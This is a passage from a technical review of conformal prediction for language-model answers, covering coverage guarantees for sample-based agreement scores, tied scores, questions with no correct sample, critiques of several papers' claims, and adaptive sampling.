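Most of the scores put A first, but LofreeCP with λ₂ = 0.5 puts B first because it omits the similarity term for the most frequent answer. B therefore gets a bonus for resembling A, while A gets none. B moves ahead when 0.6 × λ₂ exceeds the 0.2 difference between their frequencies, which happens at any λ₂ above one third. The change happens to favour the correct answer here, but a wrong runner-up that resembled a correct A would move ahead in the same way. A prediction set could then include the runner-up and leave out the majority answer.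 ConU gives every answer credit for its own group, and with these counts no similarities between 0 and 1 could put B ahead of A.

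## What the coverage guarantee says and leaves out

An agreement score depends on random samples, so asking the model the same question again can change the score. The coverage theorem still applies, as long as the answers are sampled in the same way for every question.

### Coverage for scores computed from samples

The proof treats a question, its reference answer and its whole bundle of K sampled answers as a single unit:

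Wᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, Zᵢ), where Zᵢ holds the K answers sampled for question i

Units 1 to n are the calibration questions. Unit n + 1 is the new question, whose reference answer nobody has seen yet.

1. Assume that the pairs of questions and reference answers are exchangeable, and that the model produces every bundle by the same random rule, with fresh randomness for each question. Swapping two questions then swaps their bundles too and leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the units are exchangeable.
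2. Apply one fixed procedure to every unit: group the samples, find the correct answer with the correctness test, and compute its score. The same procedure applied to exchangeable units gives exchangeable scores, s₁ to sₙ₊₁.
3. Sort all n + 1 scores, putting tied scores in random order. The new question's score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. If R is its place, P(R ≤ k) = k / (n + 1).
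4. If R ≤ k, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before the new one. The k-th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold, is then at least as large as the new score, so the prediction set contains the correct answer.

With k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, this gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ P(R ≤ k) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

*Conformal Cascade* proves the first two steps as a lemma for the formula one minus frequency and notes that they also hold for any other fixed formula. The last two steps are the usual conformal argument, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) writes out with the same random ordering of ties.

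The coverage guarantee does not require the K samples for one question to be independent. Mouzouni points out that correlated samples only make the ranking noisier. If every pair of samples has a correlation of ρ, K samples are equivalent to about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten samples with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to fewer than four. The prediction sets may grow as a result, but the coverage bound does not change.

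*Conformal Cascade* warns that software for running language models may make questions in the same batch dependent by reusing random seeds or sharing cached computation, and that the proof then needs to be rechecked. Sharing one seed across all the calibration questions and the new one would be harmless, because it would affect them all alike. But if the calibration run used one seed and the deployed system another, an unusual calibration seed could shift all n calibration scores together without shifting the new question's score.

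Prediction sets can become extremely large when the score is poor. *Conformal Cascade* drew 16 samples per question from a small Llama model and set α to 0.10. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four options, 95.6% of the prediction sets contained exactly one answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with up to ten options, no set was that small, and the median set contained all ten options, which is valid but doesn't help the user narrow down the answer.

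### Conditions for reusing a threshold

"The same random rule" in step 1 covers everything that affects the samples: the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the rule for how many answers to draw. The "fixed procedure" in step 2 covers the grouping rule, the score and the correctness test. Mouzouni therefore treats the threshold as a property of a model together with its settings. A user needs a new calibration run after turning on extended reasoning, after the provider updates the model, or when the kind of questions changes.

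As with LofreeCP's weights, the user has to tune the similarity threshold of a grouping rule on separate data. If the user picks the values that work best on the calibration questions, correct answers to those questions will tend to get lower scores than correct answers to new questions, and the conformal threshold will be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same problem for a model that has overfitted its training data. The problem doesn't arise if the tuning data are independent of the calibration and test questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable given the tuning data. This holds if the user shuffles one pool of questions and splits it into parts for tuning, calibration and testing.

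The guarantee also requires the correct answer to be among the candidates. In a multiple-choice test, every option is a candidate, even if the model never chose it. If the score is one minus the option's frequency among the samples, an option that was never sampled scores 1 and enters the set when the threshold is 1. For free text, a practical system can return only answers it has sampled, so the guarantee fails if too many questions have no correct sample. ConU, by Wang and colleagues, assumes that every calibration and test question has at least one correct sample, so its guarantee applies only to such questions.

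### Ties raise coverage above the target

If no two scores can be equal, coverage is exactly k / (n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1 / (n + 1). This gives the two-sided bound that often accompanies the theorem:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

When scores tie, the lower bound still holds because a score in one of the first k places is still at or below the threshold, as step 4 requires. The upper bound is no longer guaranteed, because scores after place k may also equal the threshold, and the prediction set includes those answers too. If at most d scores after place k can tie with the threshold, coverage can reach (k + d) / (n + 1).

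In the 99-question example, with a target of 80%, the two-sided bound would cap coverage at 81%, but the ties raise coverage to about 92%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general upper bound on coverage that adds the probability that the new score equals at least one calibration score. For agreement scores, this probability is close to 1. Sixteen samples allow only 17 different frequencies, so with hundreds of calibration questions, almost every new score equals one already in the calibration set. The bound then places no limit on coverage.

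Some papers on language models overlook the condition that scores must not tie. Campos and colleagues state the two-sided bound without mentioning ties. Mouzouni first limits the upper bound to scores without ties, but applies it in a later theorem to ranks, which tie constantly. Breaking ties at random between the answer groups of one question doesn't help, since hundreds of questions still share rank 1. Mouzouni's own results exceed the upper bound of 90.2%. At a target of 90%, GPT-4.1's sets covered 95.6% of the test questions on GSM8K and 97.6% on TruthfulQA, with 95% confidence intervals that start at 93% and 96%. Even the smallest set the method can return contains the majority answer, which was correct that often on its own.

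*Conformal Cascade* acknowledges that the upper bound fails for its frequency score. It still recommends at least 200 calibration questions to keep coverage from exceeding the target by more than half a percentage point, but that limit is the bound for scores without ties. In its experiments with Llama models at α = 0.10, four of eight benchmarks had no misses. This can happen when none of the model's sampled answers was correct on more than a tenth of the calibration questions. Those questions all score 1, so the threshold becomes 1 and every set includes every option.

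A user can restore the upper bound by adding a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use. The scores are then distinct and coverage is exactly k / (n + 1), but two runs on identical samples can return different sets.

### What the 90% averages over

When scores are computed from sampled answers, marginal coverage is an average over those samples as well as over questions and calibration sets. Variation between calibration sets matters most to someone who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months.

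For a fixed calibration set, coverage is some particular number, which may lie above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution across calibration sets, a result they credit to Vovk. For scores without ties, it is a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

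The brackets mean rounding down. For n = 100 and α = 0.10, l is 10 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The table shows how often a calibration set of 100 or 1,000 questions gives coverage in each range.

| Coverage over all future questions | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | 5.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 39.6% | about 48% |
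| 0.90 to 0.95 | 52.1% | about 52% |
| Above 0.95 | 2.8% | under 0.1% |

A user with 100 calibration questions has a 45% chance of getting coverage below the target, though usually not far below. With 1,000 questions the chance is about 48%, but coverage will typically be between 0.88 and 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 questions enough for most purposes.

Ties change these figures in the user's favour. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) states that coverage given the calibration set stochastically dominates the Beta distribution, so the chance of falling below any given level is no greater than the formula implies. For an agreement score calibrated on 100 questions, the chance of coverage below 0.85 is therefore at most 5.5%.

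Coverage observed on a finite test set varies even more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of this observed coverage for scores without ties. With 100 calibration and 100 test questions at α = 0.10, the standard deviation is about 4.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 86% is within the expected variation. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a better check: saving all the scores, reshuffling them into calibration and test parts at least 100 times, and averaging the coverage. This requires no further sampling from the language model.

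The same variation affects Mouzouni's "reliability level", a number meant to show how much a user can trust a model's majority answers on a task. It is the number of calibration questions with a correct majority answer, divided by n + 1. Mouzouni presents it as a guaranteed lower bound on the coverage of the majority answer, within 1 / (n + 1) of the coverage on test questions. But the theorem requires the user to choose α before looking at the calibration scores, and the reliability level is calculated from those scores.

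The reliability level is slightly too low on average, but it will still be too high if the model happens to do unusually well on the calibration set. If the true accuracy is 95%, the level's standard deviation is about one percentage point with 500 calibration questions and three points with 50, the number of human judgments that Mouzouni calls sufficient. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6% and a test coverage of 95.6%. That gap is five times the stated maximum, but no larger than one would expect from chance.

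Averaging over questions can also hide large differences between them. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people are in group A and 10% are in group B. A procedure that always covers A and never covers B has 90% coverage. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every question. Some methods can, however, balance coverage between groups that the user defines in advance.

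### What counts as correct

The guarantee is about answers that pass the correctness test, so 90% coverage means something different under ConU's similarity test than under Kuhn and colleagues' word-overlap test.

A lenient test accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. For example, a similarity test might well accept the protein variant KRAS G12D when the right answer is KRAS G12C, because the names differ by only one letter. Suppose the model gives the wrong variant in five of ten samples and the right one in three. If the user records the lowest score among the answers that pass, this calibration question contributes 0.5 instead of 0.7. Enough cases like this lower the threshold and make the sets smaller, which looks like an improvement.

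Coverage under the lenient test is still at least 1 − α, but real coverage can be lower. If 920 of 1,000 sets contain an answer that passes, and in 60 of those every passing answer is wrong, real coverage is 86%. Real coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the share of questions whose sets pass only because of wrong answers. The user can estimate ε by checking some of the passing answers by hand.

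A strict test, which accepts only correct answers but rejects some of them because of their wording, has the opposite effect. Suppose the reference is "1998", seven samples give the correct date as "1 October 1998", and three give "1998". Requiring an exact string match gives a score of 0.7 instead of 0.3. Higher scores raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger. Every set that passes the test contains a correct answer, so real coverage is at least as high as coverage under the test. But if the test rejects every correct sample, the question is scored as if the model had never given a correct answer, and no finite threshold can cover it.

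A strict test is safer when a perfect one isn't available, because its mistakes make the sets longer but don't make the coverage claim false. Many real tests make both kinds of mistake, and finding out which kind is more common requires checking by hand.

The choice of how correctness is checked can change the result considerably. In Mouzouni's experiment on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests, the majority answer passed the tests on 64.6% of the problems. When a language model graded the programs by reading them, without being able to run them, measured accuracy was 91.5%. If the threshold were calibrated on those grades, the guarantee would apply to programs the model rates as correct, whether or not they work.

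### When a model repeats a wrong answer

Even with a perfect test and a large calibration set, the misses can fall on the questions where the samples agree most. Suppose a user calibrates on 1,000 questions with ten samples each, and every question gets two distinct answers. On 700 questions the samples split 9 to 1, and in 70 of these the answer that appears once is correct. On the other 300 the samples split 6 to 4, and one of the two answers is always correct. An answer's nonconformity score is one minus its share of the ten samples.

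| Split | Correct answer | Questions | Score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | the frequent one | 630 | 0.1 |
| 6 to 4 | the frequent one | 180 | 0.4 |
| 6 to 4 | the less frequent one | 120 | 0.6 |
| 9 to 1 | the lone one | 70 | 0.9 |

At α = 0.10, k is 901. The first three rows contain 930 questions and the first two only 810, so the 901st score is 0.6. The rule keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 0.4.

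Suppose we apply this rule to 1,000 new questions with the same proportions. The 300 questions that split 6 to 4 get both answers, so their sets always contain the right answer. The 700 that split 9 to 1 get only the frequent answer, which is wrong on 70 of them. Coverage is 93%, above the target, and the average set has 1.3 answers. But all 70 misses are in the single-answer sets, so 10% of the sets that look certain are wrong.

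The single-answer sets in the example could be wrong more often without breaking the guarantee. If the lone answer were correct on 99 of the 700 questions instead of 70, the 901st score would still be 0.6. Coverage would be 90.1%, but 14.1% of the single-answer sets would be wrong. With one more such question, the 901st score would be 0.9, every set would contain both answers, and coverage would rise to 100%.

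Mouzouni argues that conformal calibration makes a model's systematic errors visible through larger sets. This holds for errors common enough to raise the threshold, which makes the sets grow for all questions. It doesn't hold for the 70 questions in the example, because each of them gets a set of one answer, just like the 630 on which the model is right.

This matters for any system that answers whenever the set contains a single answer, as *Conformal Cascade* does. For a cascade of two models, each calibrated at α, its theorem limits the share of all questions that get a wrong single answer to 2α, but it doesn't limit the share of single answers that are wrong. Limiting that share requires the further assumption that coverage stays at 1 − α among the questions each model accepts. The paper says that this doesn't follow from conformal prediction, and its records weren't detailed enough to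 check it. With Llama models at α = 0.10, the final sets missed the correct answer on 13.0% of questions from the medical exam MedMCQA and 12.4% from the science test ARC-Challenge. Both rates are above α but within the 2α limit of 20%.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because it estimates the model's own probabilities more precisely, and here the model is more likely to give the wrong answer. Suppose that on one of the 70 questions the model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the correct answer with probability 0.1. The correct answer then has a 1.3% chance of reaching a frequency of 0.4 in ten samples, and about a 0.04% chance in 20. Recalibrating with more samples would leave the threshold close to 0.6, because the calibration questions have the same pattern.

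Mouzouni calls such errors stable hallucinations and shows that majority voting makes them look more certain as K grows. Voting settles on an error only if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. The paper's condition, that the correct answer has a probability of one half or less, is too broad, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 will win in the long run against two wrong ones with 0.3 each.

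Lowering the target error rate covers the 70 questions, but it also adds a wrong answer to 630 sets that contained only the correct one. At α = 0.05, k is 951 and the threshold is 0.9, so every set contains both answers. The rank score already gives the same result at α = 0.10, because the correct answer ranks second on 190 of the 1,000 questions. No score that uses only the counts can do better, because all 700 questions have the same 9 to 1 split and telling the 70 from the 630 requires other information.

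## When none of the sampled answers is correct

In the example with 1,000 questions, the model gave the correct answer at least once to every question. Real models sometimes answer a question ten or twenty times without being right once, and then the set can't include a correct answer at any threshold.

### Attainable coverage

Attainable coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the K sampled answers is correct. Let Z(x) be the sampled answers to question x, and C(x) a prediction set chosen from them. C(x) can contain a correct answer only if Z(x) contains one, so

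P(C(X) contains a correct answer) ≤ P(Z(X) contains a correct answer)

The right-hand side of the inequality is attainable coverage. The inequality holds for any score, threshold or number of calibration questions. Returning every sampled answer reaches this limit, and no other selection from the same samples can exceed it.

Suppose a user has 99 calibration questions and a target error rate of 0.10, as before, but 12 of the questions have no correct sample. The user gives these 12 an infinite score, since there is no correct answer to rank. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and only 87 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite. A system limited to its samples can at most return all of them. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, these sets will include a correct answer for about 87 in 99 questions, or 88%, which is below the 90% target.

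For the threshold to be finite, k = ⌈100(1 − α)⌉ must be at most 87, so α must be at least 0.13. In general, if m of the n calibration questions have no correct sample, the threshold is finite when

α ≥ (m + 1) / (n + 1)

The 88% figure is an estimate from a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for 87 out of 99 runs from about 80% to 93%, so 90% coverage might still be attainable on future questions. The user would need more calibration questions to find out.

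### Infinite scores and infinite thresholds

LofreeCP treats these questions in the same way. If the correct answer to a calibration question is missing from the samples, Su and colleagues set that answer's score to infinity. For a new question, they keep the sampled answers that score below the threshold. This is sound while the threshold is finite. If no sample for a new question is correct, the correct answer scores above the threshold. The question then correctly counts as a miss in the conformal argument, because the kept answers don't include the correct one.

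The proof of coverage shows that the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. If both are infinite, this condition holds even though none of the sampled answers is correct, so a prediction set limited to those answers can't contain a correct one. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage only if the prediction set for an infinite threshold contains every possible answer, including those the model never gave.

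In a multiple-choice test, a system can do this by returning all the options, as *Conformal Cascade* does. Nobody can list every possible answer to a free-text question, so there the system would have to report that it can't use its samples to narrow the answer down at the requested error rate.

A finite threshold doesn't prove that the target coverage is attainable either. Suppose the true share of questions with no correct sample is 12%, and a user draws 99 questions for calibration at α = 0.10. The threshold is finite if at most nine of the 99 have no correct sample, which happens about 24% of the time. Coverage on future questions is then at most 88%, but the user can't tell this from the calibration. In the other 76% of cases the threshold is infinite, and returning every possible answer gives 100% coverage. Averaged over all calibration sets, coverage is at least 90%, as the theorem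 guarantees. If an infinite threshold returned only the sampled answers, the average would be at most 88%.

The results for LofreeCP start at fairly high error rates, probably for this reason. With Llama-2-13b, Su and colleagues report results for error rates of at least 0.20 on TriviaQA and at least 0.35 on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people asked a search engine. At these minimum rates, coverage was 80.1% and 65.1%, matching the targets of 80% and 65%. On WebQuestions, the average set grew from 1.06 answers at an error rate of 0.50 to 5.33 at 0.35. Su and colleagues note that Vicuna-7b, a less capable model, could produce prediction sets only at higher error rates than the Llama models.

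### Removing the questions from the calibration set

ConU avoids infinite scores by calibrating only on questions with at least one correct sample. In the 99-question example, it drops 12 questions and calibrates on the other 87. The threshold is then the 80th smallest of the 87 scores (⌈88 × 0.90⌉ = 80), which is finite.

The sets are therefore guaranteed to cover at least 90% of the new questions that have a correct sample. If 88% of all questions have one, coverage over all questions is between about 79% (0.90 × 0.88) and 88%. A user who reads the guarantee as 90% coverage of all questions could overestimate coverage by about 11 percentage points. They also can't tell which new questions the guarantee applies to, since checking whether a sample is correct requires knowing the answer.

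*Beyond Surface Statistics* keeps the questions with no correct sample and gives them an infinite score. It argues that removing them changes the calibration distribution, which can be especially harmful when the calibration questions and the new questions come from different subjects. The share of questions with no correct sample may differ greatly between subjects, and a filtered calibration set contains no information about that share.

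The proof of ConU's guarantee by Wang and colleagues requires only exchangeability and at least one correct answer among the samples, although Mouzouni claims that the guarantee requires calibrated token probabilities. In 2024, ConU and LofreeCP both gave conformal guarantees without access to a model's internals, before the rank score that Mouzouni describes as the first to do so.

### The lowest error rate the samples allow

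A user could instead find out which targets are feasible before calibrating. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, compute a "minimum risk level" from the calibration set. In the notation above, it is

m / (n + 1)

For 12 questions out of 99, this gives 0.12. Li and colleagues state that their procedure reaches the desired coverage for any α at or above this level.

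The paper's threshold rule needs a slightly higher α than the stated minimum. For each possible threshold, the rule counts the calibration questions whose prediction sets contain no correct answer, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. It then picks the threshold that gives the smallest sets while keeping this ratio at or below α. Even the loosest threshold, which returns every sample, fails on the m questions with no correct sample, so the ratio can't be lower than (m + 1) / (n + 1). In the example, this lower limit is 13/100, so the rule finds no valid threshold at α = 0.12, even though that value meets the stated minimum. The true minimum is 0.13, the same as for split conformal prediction with infinite scores.

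The discrepancy comes from one step in Li and colleagues' derivation. Among the n calibration questions and the new one, the share with no correct sample is (m + l) / (n + 1), where l is 1 if the new question has no correct sample and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues say they replace the unknown l with its upper bound, 1, which would give the correct minimum, but their printed formula omits l, as if it were 0. *Beyond Surface Statistics* states the same minimum as Li and colleagues, and its threshold rule also requires one more miss in the numerator.

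The error shrinks as the calibration set grows, from about two percentage points with 50 questions to one point with 99 and 0.05 points with 2,000. Sampling variation usually matters more, since m can be unusually low in a particular calibration set. In the earlier case, where by chance nine or fewer questions had no correct sample, the user would not have detected the problem even by checking α against the corrected minimum.

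Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six question-answering datasets. They used 4,000 questions per dataset and 20 samples per question, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. Coverage typically fell short of the target when α was below the minimum risk level; otherwise, it was close to the target or above it. With this many questions, the missing 1 in the formula would have little visible effect on coverage.

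The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with different correctness tests, which accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. However, a stricter test raised the minimum risk level because it accepted fewer sampled answers. Attainable coverage therefore depends on the correctness test as well as the model.

Li and colleagues tested versions of the nonconformity score with some parts removed. The full score combines token probabilities, similarity between samples and the size of each answer group. Removing parts had little effect on coverage but noticeably changed the average set size.

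Li and colleagues also compared attainable coverage with the accuracy of the single answer their search procedure found most probable. Attainable coverage was generally higher, and the gap widened as the correctness test became stricter. The gap is the most that returning several sampled answers can add to the single answer's accuracy.

### GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks

Mouzouni's experiments show how attainable coverage compares with the target for a more capable model. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 with ten samples per question, the rank score and a 90% target. The attainable coverage column uses up to 20 samples per question, so it may be slightly above what ten samples allow.

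| Benchmark | Test questions | Majority answer correct | Coverage of the sets | Attainable coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 82 | 64.6% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 1.32 |
| BigBench, film recommendations | 125 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 1.10 |
| MMLU | 500 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 84.8% | 1.11 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 409 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 1.00 |

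Coverage exceeded the target on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where many scores are tied, but fell short on HumanEval, BigBench and MMLU. These shortfalls are too large to be chance, since the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals (79%, 85% and 87%, respectively) are all below the target. On every benchmark, coverage came within 2.5 percentage points of the highest level attainable from the sampled answers. On MMLU, the prediction sets included the correct answer four percentage points more often than the majority answer was correct, and perfect selection from 20 samples would have added only one more point.

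Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions with no correct sample, and the table supports this. But Mouzouni incorrectly states that the size of the shortfall equals the share of such questions. On MMLU, coverage was 6.2 points below the 90% target, while 15.2% of the questions had no correct sample. That share is close to the total miss rate of 16.2%, which includes the 10% miss rate that the target allows.

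Some of the paper's other MMLU figures conflict with the table. For the same model, target and number of samples, Mouzouni reports an average coverage of 97.9% over 100 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The comparison of nonconformity scores gives 98.0%. If 15.2% of the questions had no correct sample, as the paper reports, coverage could not exceed 84.8%, which is consistent with the table's 83.8% but not with either of these figures. They would make sense as coverage among only the questions that had a correct sample, which Mouzouni puts at 98.8% for MMLU.

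High coverage among questions with a correct sample is weak evidence that the calibration worked, because a system that returned every sampled answer without calibration would have 100% coverage. Mouzouni reports at least 96% on all five benchmarks and concludes that the calibration itself did not fail. But the sets for MMLU contained up to two answers, and the model rarely gave more than two different answers to the same question, so most correct samples were bound to be included.

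### The claim that coverage holds for any model

Mouzouni presents a theorem that coverage is at least 1 − α for any model, including one that has no chance of giving a correct answer. But coverage for such a model is zero if the prediction set is, as Mouzouni defines it, the ranked list of sampled answers cut off at the threshold. Every calibration question gets an infinite score, so the threshold is infinite and the set is the whole list, which contains no correct answer.

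For the theorem to hold, the definition would have to return every possible answer when the threshold is infinite. The paper comes close to this when it remarks that a completely broken model gets an infinite threshold, "honestly reflecting failure", but its experiments use only the answers the model gave.

By the paper's definitions, the thresholds for HumanEval, BigBench and MMLU should also have been infinite. On MMLU, with 500 calibration questions, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, so it is finite only if at most 49 questions have no correct sample. If the calibration questions resembled the test questions, about 76 of them had no correct sample. But Mouzouni reports a threshold of 2 for all three benchmarks. Mouzouni explains in a remark that the threshold stays finite in practice because the samples contain few distinct answers, and acknowledges that coverage then falls below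 the target. This effectively replaces infinity with a small number, so the theorem no longer applies.

MMLU and the film recommendation task are multiple-choice, so Mouzouni could have restored the coverage guarantee by returning every option when the threshold was infinite, though those sets would have been useless for choosing an answer. This wouldn't work for HumanEval, which asks for programs, because a system can't return the set of all possible programs. At the rate seen in the test half, the smallest α that gives a finite threshold on HumanEval is about 0.28.

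The paper also claims that the threshold is infinite if the share of questions on which a single sample has less than a 1/K chance of being correct exceeds α. This condition is too broad, because many of these questions will still get a correct sample. With K = 10 and a 9% chance per sample, all ten samples are wrong only 39% of the time. If 12% of questions were like this and the rest always had a correct sample, fewer than 5% of scores would be infinite on average, so the threshold at α = 0.10 would usually be finite. The condition should refer to the share of questions whose samples are all wrong.

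Mouzouni calls the share of questions with no correct sampled answer the model's "capability gap", although it reflects how varied the answers are as well as the model's ability. On a test with four options, ten random guesses would include the correct answer 94% of the time. On MMLU, at least one of Mistral Small's samples was correct for 87.0% of questions, slightly more than for GPT-4.1. Mistral Small's prediction sets were also larger, averaging 1.32 answers compared with 1.11 for GPT-4.1. A model that repeats the same wrong answer can have lower attainable coverage than a less capable model whose answers vary more.

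### Small sets with no correct answer

A prediction set can't contain more distinct answers than the model gave, so if the model keeps giving the same few answers, the set stays small even when the samples can't meet the coverage target.

In the HumanEval results, for example, the only two answer groups are passing and failing programs, so any set containing both includes a correct program. The sets average 1.32 groups over 82 problems, so 26 sets contain both groups and 56 contain only one. All 24 misses must be among the 56 single-group sets, so 43% of those contain only failing programs.

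In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) found the same problem with three open models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote five reworded or clarified versions of each question and answered each version ten times. Azizi grouped the 50 answers by embedding similarity and calibrated the prediction sets for 90% coverage. He did not remove questions from the calibration set when none of their sampled answers was correct.

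Reported coverage equalled attainable coverage to three decimal places in 16 of the 18 combinations of the three models and six datasets. Attainable coverage reached 90% in only two combinations, both on AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions. It was lowest for Google's Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, where coverage and attainable coverage were both 20.7%. The prediction sets there averaged 1.66 answers, and about one in five contained the correct answer.

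Azizi's method, CAELUM, enlarges a question's prediction set when the model's answers disagree. It separates disagreement between answers to different rewordings of the question from disagreement among answers to the same rewording, and a tuned weight sets how much the second kind counts. In an experiment with 30 combinations of models and datasets, varying this weight from 0 to 100 changed the set size for an average of only 3.6% of test questions. Most sets had probably already reached their size limit, so a better score could improve little.

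When Azizi generated new answers to the same questions with the same number of samples, attainable coverage rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The larger model reached 57.4% on PopQA, another factual dataset, and 36.6% on SimpleQA. These are all fairly small models, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of the strongest current systems.

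The measurements also depend on a rather lenient matching rule, which accepts an answer based on shared text, word overlap or embedding similarity. Azizi had a language model review the rejected answers but did not check all the accepted ones. Some of the reported coverage may therefore come from wrong answers that resemble the reference answer.

### Predicting which questions have a correct sample

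Before the model answers, Azizi also tries to identify which questions conformal prediction can handle. A small classifier, trained on separate data, uses the question's embedding and some surface features to predict whether the samples will contain a correct answer. The threshold for the approved questions comes only from the calibration questions that the classifier also approved.

The classifier makes mistakes, and the guarantee takes them into account. Let ρ be the share of approved questions that turn out to have no correct sample. Then

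1 − α − ρ ≤ P(C(X) contains a correct answer | the classifier approves X) ≤ 1 − ρ

The upper bound is the attainable coverage of the approved questions. For the lower bound, at least a share 1 − α of the approved questions have scores at or below the threshold, by the usual conformal argument. Azizi gives a question with no correct sample the worst finite score instead of an infinite one, so its score can be at or below a finite threshold. At most a share ρ of the approved questions can meet the threshold without a correct sample, and subtracting them gives the lower bound, 1 − α − ρ.

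With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.12, coverage is between 78% and 88%. A classifier that approved every question in the 12-in-99 example would give roughly these bounds. A better classifier reduces ρ by approving fewer questions that have no correct sample. If ρ exceeds α, no threshold can reach the target coverage within the approved group.

Azizi tested this on five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using the same six datasets and four random splits. Average coverage was 0.74 among the approved questions and 0.65 among all questions. The average was higher among the approved questions because the classifier selected those on which the model was more likely to have a correct answer, so the increase doesn't mean that the method found more correct answers. Coverage among the approved questions was still well below the target of 0.90. By the two bounds, an average of 0.74 implies that between 16%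 and 26% of these questions had no correct sample.

The averages also cover only 78 of 120 evaluations, leaving out the cases where the classifier did worst. In the other 42, the data contained only one kind of outcome or the classifier's AUROC was below 0.55, barely better than chance. Azizi replaced the classifier's predictions in these cases with the true labels, which a user wouldn't have. Including them raises the average for the approved group to 0.83, but this increase reflects the true labels more than the classifier's performance.

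The classifier's average AUROC was only 0.67 even in the 78 evaluations. The learned classifier produced its largest gains on PopQA, but 19 of the 20 combinations of model and split on that dataset failed Azizi's check of whether coverage was close enough to the target.

Different models tended to fail on the same questions. The labels for whether a question had a correct sample matched between pairs of models 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% if the failures had been unrelated. A classifier fitted to one model's labels predicted another model's labels with an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the labels it was fitted to. But Azizi fitted and scored these classifiers on the same questions, so the results don't show how well they would work on new ones.

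A detector has more information after the model has answered. Azizi built a second detector that uses the 50 sampled answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.780 over 29 combinations of models and datasets. Disagreement within the reworded questions alone reached 0.696. The samples therefore give some indication that the correct answer is missing, but the model has to generate all 50 before the detector can use them.

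## Deciding how many answers to sample

Most of the methods so far draw the same number of answers, often ten or twenty, for every question. That number is too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. If each draw has a 30% chance of being correct, five draws include a correct answer 83% of the time, and ten draws include one 97% of the time. If the chance is only 3%, ten draws include a correct answer 26% of the time, and fifty draws include one 78% of the time. More draws raise attainable coverage, but each one takes time and money.

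If the chance p of a correct draw were known, the number of draws needed would follow directly. All k independent draws are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most α when

k ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For α = 0.10, this gives 7 draws when p is 0.30 and 76 when p is 0.03. Because p is unknown for a new question, a practical method must use other information, such as the answers already drawn or the wording of the question.

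### Conformal Language Modeling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a procedure that draws answers one at a time and applies three rules to each new answer as it builds the prediction set.

1. Quality: discard the answer if its estimated quality is below a threshold λ₂. The quality estimate is the probability that the model gave the text, adjusted for length.
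2. Similarity: discard the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set. The limit is λ₁, and the measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.
3. Stopping: add the answer to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached λ₃. Otherwise draw again, up to a maximum of 20 draws in the experiments.

Quach and colleagues tried several confidence scores for the set: the number of draws so far, the highest quality of any answer in the set, and the sum of the qualities.

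The similarity rule discards repeated answers, which a frequency score counts as evidence. If the first five answers to the question about Australia's capital are all Canberra, a frequency score treats the repetition as a sign that Canberra is right. Conformal Language Modeling discards the last four, so the highest quality and the summed quality don't change after the first draw. The quality estimate retains some of the information, because an answer that the model often repeats usually has a high probability. But if the confidence score is only the number of draws, five answers of Canberra count the same as five different cities. Discarding near-duplicates makes more sense for long texts, because they rarely match exactly and a set of near-copies would be tedious to read.

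With three thresholds to choose, the user can't simply sort one list of scores and read off the k-th. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn then Test, a framework that treats the choice of thresholds as a series of statistical tests. They define a finite number of settings for (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), run the procedure with each setting on the n calibration questions, and count the questions whose set contains no correct answer. If there are m such misses, the p-value for the hypothesis that the setting's true miss rate exceeds α is

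P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m)

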